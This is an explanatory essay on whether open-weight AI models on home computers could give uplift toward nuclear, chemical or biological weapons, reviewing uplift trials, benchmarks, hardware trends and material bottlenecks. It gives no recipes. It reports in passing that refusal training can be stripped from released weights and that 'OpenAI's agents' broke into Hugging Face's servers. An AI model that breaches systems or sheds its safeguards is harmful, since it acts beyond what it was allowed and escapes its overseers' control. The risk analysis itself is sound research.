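# Open-weight AI models on personal computers and the risk of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

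## The claim that a laptop model cannot help build a weapon

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish some of the strongest ones, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have published others. For several years, people who work on AI policy have worried that open-weight models could help an individual or a small group build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

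People often argue that a model good enough to help build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon is far too big for a home computer, that the versions small enough to fit are too weak, and that computers no longer improve fast enough to close the gap. This argument has considerable merit, though it looked stronger in early 2025 than it does in late 2026. Whether it still holds depends on facts about laboratory work, computer memory, the training of small models and the market for rented computers, which people tend to treat as a single issue.

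The worry centres on individuals because, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources for one, and wide access to AI could narrow that gap.

### What publishing the weights changes

A language model is essentially a very large table of numbers, called parameters or weights. A current model has billions of them. During training, the developer repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Later rounds of training push the model towards giving useful answers and refusing dangerous requests. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. The computer uses the question and the stored numbers to calculate a reply piece by piece, without changing those numbers. One answer takes a tiny fraction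 of the computing that training took, so a person who could never have made a model may well be able to run it.

The weights of a closed model such as Claude stay on machines that the company controls, and every question goes to those machines. The company can inspect the traffic, block a request, close an account or quickly change the model. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, revealed that people had used it "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said it had banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* noted that Anthropic could discover this partly because it oversees a closed system.

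Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on a local machine or on one they pay for in the cloud without sharing any data with the developer, according to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. A hospital or a bank may want this for confidentiality, but it also prevents the developer from seeing misuse.

The developer also loses control of the model's behaviour. The model's training to refuse requests is stored in the same table of numbers as everything else it learned, and anyone who has the table can change it. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American policy institute, says that developers of a released model "can no longer enforce safety controls". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), written for the company's own open-weight models, acknowledges that malicious parties could enhance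 a model's harmful capabilities, and concludes that a developer should test for this before release.

No one can take back a release. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 think-tank report, describes open weights as having "no undo button", since people can copy and share the files indefinitely. The report also cautions that open-weight models vary widely in size. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models, some were about 400 times larger than others. A claim about what open-weight models can or cannot do is therefore usually about models at one end of that range.

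This became a political dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as an open-weight model that approached the performance of the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. An attack on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, supports their argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the guardrails on closed models blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used open-weight models instead.

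Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubts the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. He gives the example of biology, where an attacker might need only widely available materials, while a defence against a new pathogen takes years to roll out.

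### Who offers the reassurance, and who disputes it

The reassuring claim that a laptop model cannot help build a weapon comes in several versions, which do not all mean the same thing. An early official version appears in undated slides for a committee of the California State Assembly, written some time after early 2024. According to the slides, developers cannot patch open-weight models the way they patch closed ones, but these models "remain less capable for the moment". This claim is only about how open-weight models compared with closed ones when the slides were written.

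OpenAI's version of the claim, from August 2025, rests on tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology tasks related to creating threats, to see what a determined outsider might get out of it. The trained model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of biological risk. OpenAI added that the release changed little, because on most of its biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. This argument does not depend on the model being too big for a home computer, and the larger gpt-oss model does run on an expensive laptop.

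*Apertus* is a family of medium-sized open models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) leaves out tests for biological weapons because making them requires specialised equipment, and for nuclear weapons because the components are so hard to procure and assemble. It says such tests matter for frontier models but "are not a primary concern for a medium-sized open-weight model". The report therefore gives two reasons, the size of the model and the difficulty of the physical work, but explains only the second. For the kinds of weapon they did examine, the developers found that versions without safeguards wrote realistic-looking text that was not enough on its own to make anything at home and added nothing to what is on the web.

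People on both sides of this argument quote Amodei's remarks of February 2025, usually in shortened form. He made them in an interview with Jordan Schneider for the newsletter ChinaTalk, just after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. Amodei said Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that isn't on Google and isn't easy to find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. The model did badly because it failed to refuse, not because it was found to know more than its rivals. Amodei also said, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but added that "later this year, perhaps next year, they might be".

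These remarks are now twenty months old, and they were thin evidence even at the time. Amodei gave no scores, and he spoke of "the DeepSeek models" without separating the full-size R1 from the much smaller versions that DeepSeek had published alongside it. He was also talking about a commercial rival. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translated some Chinese commentators who accused Americans of using safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". His timing has held up fairly well, at least by Anthropic's own assessment. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with ordinary technical backgrounds to make and use biological weapons. But Opus 4 was a closed model with extra safeguards, and being unable to rule out such help is much weaker evidence than having shown it.

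Steven Adler, who once led this kind of testing at OpenAI, argued in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) that, after this announcement, nobody should assume AI is still too limited to do serious harm. He accepts that R1 itself posed little specific risk, because the abilities it reproduced were general reasoning skills. His concern is the time between a closed model reaching a dangerous level and a freely downloadable one doing so, which he put at months. In October 2026, Guerra reported that the open-weight models her team at RAND had tested were "quite comparable" in capability to frontier models.

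Others dispute this reassurance more bluntly. Brent and McKelvey (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from 2026, says that even people who warn about AI leave open models out of their forecasts, and cites a piece by Amodei of nearly 20,000 words that never mentions them. *Small models, big threats* (2026) comes closest to directly challenging the laptop part of the claim. It collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 models and found that the size a model needs for a competitive score fell more than tenfold in a year. It also simulated digital harms such as extortion and voice-cloning fraud, nearly all of which ran easily on consumer hardware, but it did not simulate any harms involving weapons.

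### The argument in four premises

Put together from its pieces, the full argument has four premises:

1. Useful help with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon needs a highly capable model.
2. Such a model does not fit on a personal computer, meaning any machine that an individual can buy and run at home, from an ordinary laptop to a high-end desktop.
3. Hardware will not improve enough to change this.
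4. A person without the right machine has no other private way to run the model.

If all four are true, no individual can get useful help from an open-weight model in private, now or in the near future. Privacy matters because the company behind a commercial chatbot may refuse to answer, keep a record and call the police. A person running an open-weight model on their own computer can ask without anyone watching.

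The premises are different kinds of claim. Whether a weak model can be useful depends on how people learn laboratory work, and an expert in graphics cards has no special insight into that. Whether a model fits in memory can be calculated. The third premise is a forecast, and the fourth is about what is for sale.

"Highly capable" is also misleading if it means capable relative to other models. People usually compare a laptop model with the best model in the world and are reassured to find it well behind, but growing a pathogen gets no harder when a company releases a better model. The level of capability needed to give useful help stays roughly the same while models of every size improve, so a laptop model could remain a year behind the frontier forever and still reach that level. Nobody knows where it is. If it is near Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic feared in May 2025, a laptop model a year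 behind would reach it in about May 2026.

### Replies, and a different reassurance

One objection is to premises 2 and 3, on size and hardware. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, so that the small model gains some of the large one's ability. Distillation and better training generally allow machines people already own to run more capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card could run models equal to the best of six to twelve months before, but warned that small models often do better on benchmarks than in real use. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, reports that between May 2024 and May 2026 the memory of the most expensive MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes, while the score of the best open-weight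 model that fitted in it rose from 10 to 47 on a general index of ability. The forecast that hardware would stall was correct, for memory at least, but the stall gave no protection because the models improved.

The other reply is simpler and concerns premise 4. People can rent a large computer by the hour. In the same February 2025 interview, Amodei said, while discussing profit margins, that any model "has to be served on a cloud". As a general statement this is wrong, since many models run on home computers, but it is close to true for the largest models. That supports premise 2 but not premise 4, because anyone with a payment card can rent cloud machines.

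Another argument is that even a very strong model, whether or not it runs on a laptop, would give a would-be attacker little uplift, meaning it would do little to raise their chance of success, because the main obstacles are physical. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway that includes obtaining materials, building and testing an agent, and releasing it. Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if an attack needs seven steps in a row and each has an even chance of working, the whole attack succeeds less than 1% of the time.

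If an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of the seven steps, the overall chance is about 0.8%. If AI makes one step certain, that chance doubles to about 1.6%, which is still tiny, as Olvera argues. But if AI raises the chance at every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance rises tenfold, to about 8%. Olvera's argument therefore depends on AI helping with only a few steps, and he argues that it does, since most of them require hands-on skill and equipment. The calculation also assumes one try at each step, so it understates the risk if the attacker can try again. Adler concedes that materials may limit attackers more than knowledge does, but points out that Anthropic's tests included acquiring them. Amodei worries that materials are widely available and is clearly less reassured than Guerra. How much materials limit an attacker may also differ between a virus and a nuclear bomb.

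If the physical reassurance is right, the four premises are unnecessary, because it would not matter which models fit on a laptop. The first premise would add nothing for people who offer both arguments, since even a highly capable model would not be much use.

### Running, knowing and helping

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence about one thing as evidence about another. Whether a model runs on a particular computer depends on memory and speed. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the release of a model from access to it because many people who are free to download a published model may lack the computing power to run it. But a model that does run on a cheap laptop may contain no information useful for building a weapon.

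Saying that a model "knows" something means that it gives correct answers, which examiners can test without a human user. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Recent models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%.

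Those scores overstate what novices can do with a model's help. Biology novices who took the same test with a model scored 28%, which was better than the experts but less than half the score of the best models working alone. The test was also an exam, not laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models help novices with biology tasks on a computer, but describes the carry-over to physical laboratories as "an urgent open question". In the one randomised trial that put novices at a real laboratory bench, AI gave them no significant uplift.

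## What uplift means and what trials have measured

Putting a number on uplift takes two probabilities: a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model, and the chance with the baseline, meaning whatever the person could have used without it. The most direct measure is the difference:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline)

Researchers often divide the two probabilities instead and report a ratio, such as "2.5×". Either measure can mislead on its own. Suppose a novice with a web browser has a 0.1% chance of completing a dangerous task, and a model raises this to 0.3% (these numbers are invented). The model has tripled the chance but added only 0.2 percentage points. If a thousand such people tried, three would succeed instead of one. If a model instead raised a trained biologist's chance from 40% to 60%, the ratio would be only 1.5, but a thousand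 attempts would produce 200 extra successes.

The difference is usually more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. A ratio is useful to someone who already has an estimate of the total risk and wants to know how much to adjust it. Even a small difference can matter if one success could kill very many people.

Uplift can also be negative. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions may leave a beginner worse off than a textbook would. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift" because it implies that the effect is positive. Some researchers also use the word for any improvement in human performance, harmless or not. The paper recommends that researchers instead state which AI system they tested, on what outcome, for which people and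 compared with what. Much of the disagreement about biological uplift comes from leaving out the people and the comparison.

### Who gets the help, and compared with what

A novice's chance of success is near zero, so a model can multiply it many times over and still leave it small. An expert starts with a much higher chance and may be stuck on a single step, so multiplying that chance by even a modest amount can raise it a lot. But there are far fewer experts than novices, and few experts want to hurt anyone. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare.

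Anthropic sets separate danger levels for the two groups. The lower level concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one concerns state programmes with moderate resources. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower level, but judged it far from the higher one. Part of the evidence for that judgement came from one specialist, who questioned versions of the model without safeguards over two days. The specialist found some useful help in at least one place, but about as much as the previous model gave. One person's opinion is weak evidence about experts in general. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, tested unreleased models in 2026 and still listed sophisticated planning by experts as a critical concern.

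The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of person. Anthropic measures success against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Other researchers compare a model with the internet without chatbots. These comparisons show how much AI overall has changed what people can do. A developer about to publish a new open-weight model usually asks instead how much it adds to the models people can already download. OpenAI used this comparison as part of its case for releasing gpt-oss.

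The size of the uplift depends on what a new model is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has a 1% chance of success with web search, 2% with existing models and 2.2% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 1.2 percentage points over web search but only 0.2 points over existing models. Each developer could accurately report a small uplift over existing models, but ten successive releases that each multiply the chance by 1.1 would together multiply it by about 2.6.

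Early sceptics argued that a chatbot could only repeat what a search engine would find. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that typing a question and getting one combined answer is starkly different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Researchers have used exam questions, written plans and physical laboratory work to test whether that convenience amounts to uplift. Laboratory work comes closest to the real task and costs the most to study.

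### What the knowledge tests show

The troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) come from SecureBio. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) explain that many questions include images and that the answers were meant to be impossible to simply look up online. Ho and Berg consider the VCT more informative about real risk than the other common biology tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material.

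In the version of the test that researchers usually report, each question comes with a list of statements, and the candidate must pick every true one and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in a thousand with ten. A virologist who judges nine statements out of ten correctly gets no marks for that question, which helps to explain the experts' average of about 22%. The average therefore understates how often they judge individual statements correctly.

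Published counts of the VCT's questions differ. Hindustan Times gave 322, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279, of which 172 need images, and gives results only for the other 107. A score on the text questions alone is not comparable with a score on the whole test, so ranking models by VCT figures from different companies is risky.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields. It adds that nobody knew at the time how much this would help a novice in a laboratory.

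*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested part of that question with novices who used computers but did no laboratory work. Its 57 participants worked through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between answering written questions with and without AI. The other 47 had science and programming backgrounds and did longer coding tasks, mostly one each, either with AI or without it. Those with AI could consult several leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4.

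Novices with AI models did better than novices with only the web on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), those with models scored 27.7% and those with only the web scored 5.1%.

The study's headline figure is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a difference of about 12 points and a ratio of about 3.4, so "four times as accurate" overstates the improvement.

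The VCT result also depends on very few people, because only the group of ten took the written tests, though each of them answered many questions. Participants knew whether they had AI, which might have affected how hard they tried.

On one set of problems, unlike on the others, the group with AI did no better than the unassisted group. It scored 53% against 58%, a gap too small to count as a difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the models' main advantage, which is helping people find the right literature. The result is only weak evidence for that explanation, because part of the instructions was accidentally left out and some models refused to answer. If the researchers are right, much of the uplift on computer tasks comes from better searching.

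Models working alone often beat the people using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, experts 33% and assisted novices 25%. The novices may have ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. But assisted novices matched the average model on a test about human pathogens, and they beat the best model on a very hard general exam.

When participants with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, such a mistake can waste a week of work. Almost 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. The models were mostly closed, so in this study refusals gave closed models little of the advantage they are supposed to have over open-weight ones.

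### Why benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. It is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish between models or help anyone decide whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic declared the VCT saturated in May 2025 because it had set the threshold for concern at the experts' average score, which even its previous model had exceeded. A month later, Ho and Berg described the VCT as the one common biology benchmark that was not saturated, since models still scored well below the maximum. Both descriptions are fair, because a test can still have room to compare models after they pass the threshold, but a developer can no longer use it to show that those models are safe.

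Developers rely heavily on such tests because a computer can mark them and they are cheap to repeat for every new model. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. But a fixed set of questions does not get harder as models improve. Questions with short, definite answers also suit language models well, and they leave out the parts of laboratory work that are hardest to test in an exam.

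High benchmark scores can also partly reflect memory when the questions or their answers have already been published. A few participants in the novice study found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online. Anthropic noticed that models could score very highly on some of its computational biology tasks, which were meant to test analysis, by searching the literature or recalling published work.

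Other tests have weaknesses in their design. In one widely used set, the model has to find errors planted in published laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could just read the correct version. They conclude that poor scores on biology benchmarks are good evidence that a model adds little risk, while high scores are very hard to interpret. While small models did badly, their scores supported the claim that models on laptops add little risk. Once small models do well, the same tests cannot show whether they are safe or dangerous.

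Harder questions marked by people stay useful for longer as models improve, but the scores are noisier. Anthropic also used 33 open-ended questions about biological weapons and set its threshold at beating experts on 27 of them. Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor, even though Opus 4 was the model that led the company to add safeguards. Anthropic considers the marking unreliable.

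In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks are saturated, meaning that every model answers them correctly, but that a group of hard tasks still separates stronger models from weaker ones. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Recent progress was concentrated in the hard tasks, which researchers think are relevant to real risks. An average score that has stopped moving may therefore hide gains on the tasks that matter most.

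### Written plans

Writing a plan is closer to the real task than answering questions, because the person has to decide what to ask, work over many hours and combine what they find. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of important steps.

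The internet group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of the two new models, scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports these results as 1.70-fold and 2.53-fold uplifts. The Opus 4 group scored 38 percentage points higher than the internet group.

These percentages are marks for written plans, and a score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of getting a weapon. Every participant, with or without Claude, ran into what the markers called critical failures, so even the plans written with Claude would have gone badly wrong. Anthropic's later post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that those plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

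Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, but close enough that the company decided it could not rule out danger. Ho and Berg question where these thresholds came from. With a baseline score of 25%, a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the maximum is 100%. They also note that Anthropic has not published the marking scheme, so outsiders cannot check what a mark represents.

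The groups were also tiny, so the ratio of 2.53 is far less precise than it looks. Anthropic gives a margin of plus or minus 13 points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. If those margins describe the uncertainty in each average, combining their extremes gives a ratio anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3. This calculation is crude and the extremes are unlikely, but the range runs from well below the company's lower threshold to above its upper one.

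Even so, this was more than most developers had done. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies, including DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI, and listed a human trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3. There is also some sign that uplift has increased over time. In a similar 2023 experiment cited by Anthropic, people with language models wrote attack plans that were not significantly better than those of people with only the internet. Different teams ran the two studies, so the comparison is loose, but better models are the obvious explanation.

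### The laboratory trial

Until 2026, the public evidence from real laboratories came from studies with ten people or fewer. In 2024, Anthropic ran one with eight participants doing basic procedures and found no uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, which the company took as a sign that practical inexperience might be less of an obstacle than many had assumed. How much hands-on skill matters remains in dispute, and Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for security.

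In February 2026, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, published the first large study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects.

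Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the team had registered its main measure before the work began.

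The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous biology questions. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they were randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries on search pages for the internet group. Neither group could ask for help on forums.

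The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters, multiplying them by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

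The trial had only nine completions in total, too few to draw many further conclusions. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. They later calculated that a trial with so few completions would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The study makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help in a laboratory.

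The results for single tasks look somewhat better for the group with AI, which did better on four of the five. The clearest gap was in growing and maintaining cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

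Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, so that results on the easier tasks could inform the estimates for those that hardly anyone finished. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. For completing the three central tasks together, the estimate is 1.3, with a similarly wide interval. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. The estimate of 1.4 is still the best single guess anyone has for a laboratory, and it points to some benefit, though not one close to the figures from exams and written plans.

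The results for partial progress were similar. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts the steps differently and gives 16 out of 17. People with AI started tasks more often and got further, but most people in both groups failed to finish.

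The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy anything, or link the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because they had only eight weeks and could not study at home. They also had no strong personal reason to succeed, so real attackers might be more persistent.

The trial gives a rough upper limit on how much a model running on a laptop could have helped participants in mid-2025. They had the best closed models of the time, and a weaker model on a home computer would presumably have helped them less. The study therefore supports the reassuring argument about laptops as of that summer, but the limit doesn't apply to later home models that are better than the ones the participants used.

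### How both results can be true

Anthropic's figure of 2.53 and the laboratory trial's lack of any clear effect seem to contradict each other, and people tend to quote whichever supports their view. The main figures follow, each given as both a ratio and a difference.

| Study | What people had to do | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Answer VCT questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 points |
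| Anthropic | Write a plan (average mark, Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | +38 points |
| Hong and colleagues | Grow and maintain cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | +13.5 points |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The ratio falls steadily as the task gets closer to physical work. But the studies also differ in their participants, their length and how they count success, and these differences may explain some of the fall.

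Much of the difference between the two trials' results comes from how they were scored. Anthropic gave marks for each part of a plan, while the laboratory trial's main measure gave credit only for finishing. Nobody in Anthropic's trial produced a plan free of critical failures, so it would have shown no uplift if only such plans had counted. The laboratory trial would have had a positive result if it had reported only how far people got. On either measure the two studies are fairly close, with AI helping people get further but hardly anyone finishing.

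A participant writing a plan can also copy a language model's answer straight into the document, so the marker is partly grading the model. In a laboratory, someone who may not understand the answer has to carry it out. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical terms, whereas novices don't know what to ask next and can't tell when an answer is wrong. In their trial, people who used the models more did no better on the cell task than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

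The time participants had may also matter. Over two days, a model that gathers material quickly gives its user a large advantage over someone researching a complicated subject with a search engine. Over eight weeks, the person without AI can catch up on much of the reading. Neither study tested this directly.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The novices' inexperience was therefore not the only obstacle, although many readers had taken the laboratory result to mean that the models knew enough and the novices lacked the hands-on skill to use that knowledge. The analysis also found that models from 2026 give accurate advice more often than those from mid-2025.

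This makes the trial less reassuring than it first appeared. Better models would have changed little if the novices' only problem had been poor manual skill, but developers are already working to fix bad advice, for reasons unrelated to weapons. The new analysis measured only the advice, so it doesn't show whether more accurate advice would lead more novices to finish the work.

Even a large uplift in laboratory work would raise the risk of an attack by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, and they associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A smaller increase in risk makes sense because laboratory work is only part of an attack, and some human-caused outbreaks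 would be accidents that don't involve novices. A doubling would be serious, but this is a judgement about a hypothetical uplift nearly twice as large as the highest value in the 2025 trial's interval.

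## Why nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ

Advice removes only some of the obstacles to making a weapon, and the share of the difficulty those obstacles account for varies between nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone has a one in 10,000 chance of getting the material for a weapon and a one in ten chance of then making it work. Their overall chance is one in 100,000. An adviser who filled every gap in their knowledge could raise it to one in 10,000 at most. If the numbers were swapped, so that the material was fairly easy to get and making the weapon work was very hard, the overall chance would still be one in 100,000, but the same adviser could in principle raise it to one in ten.

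The main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material. For biological weapons, the main obstacle is probably skill, but an adviser can help only with skills that can be explained in words, and experts disagree about how many can. Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in a usable form. Highly enriched uranium is made in enrichment plants, while plutonium requires reactors and reprocessing plants. These facilities are very expensive and hard to hide. In most countries, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material, under a system known as safeguards. Governments also use satellites and spies to look for secret plants.

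Knowledge about nuclear weapons is less scarce than the material needed to build them. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka (2025) describe the basic science as rather simple and easy to find in open literature, while critical design details remain secret. A model trained on public text is therefore strongest on what a person could already read. Even if a model knew the secret details, its user would still need uranium or plutonium.

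An individual would have to steal nuclear material or buy it from someone who had stolen it. At workshops held in 2025 and described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, nuclear security experts named theft of material and sabotage of a nuclear site as the most serious dangers. They thought AI might help an attacker by piecing together scattered public information about a site, which people once had to request and collate by hand. But nuclear sites have several independent layers of protection, and the strictest ones surround material that could be used in a weapon. The Forum concludes that the main bottleneck is access to the material, so strengthening the sites may do more good than focusing on AI models. The Forum's members are AI companies, which have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Bajema and Zarka reached much the same conclusion about the bottleneck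 in research for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) cite a database with only 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. The other four are 17% of the total, but that figure is not a reliable success rate. The count leaves out thefts that nobody noticed, which makes the figure too low, but it includes thefts that may have involved far too little material for a bomb, which would make it too high.

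AI could do more for a government that already has nuclear plants than for an individual, for example by helping it enrich uranium or make parts more efficiently. But such a government can also afford large computers, so the limits of a laptop hardly matter to it. An individual has neither the plant nor the material, so a better model on a laptop changes very little.

### Chemical weapons

Much of the chemistry behind chemical weapons has been in print for decades, and many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, says that a lack of practical experience in solving problems and scaling up production has held people back in the past, as has limited access to precursors (the chemicals used to make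 the final product), specialised equipment and supply chains. Governments restrict or track trade in the most sensitive precursors.

A poison does not multiply, so a chemical attack gets harder as it gets larger. Harming more people takes more poison, which means more precursors, more dangerous handling and more chances for someone to notice. It also takes a way to deliver the poison to many people at once. Figures that Gupta and colleagues took from a database of plots by individuals and non-government groups show the same pattern. The table includes radiological plots, in which someone tries to expose people to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

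| Type of plot | Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | Agent actually used | At least 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
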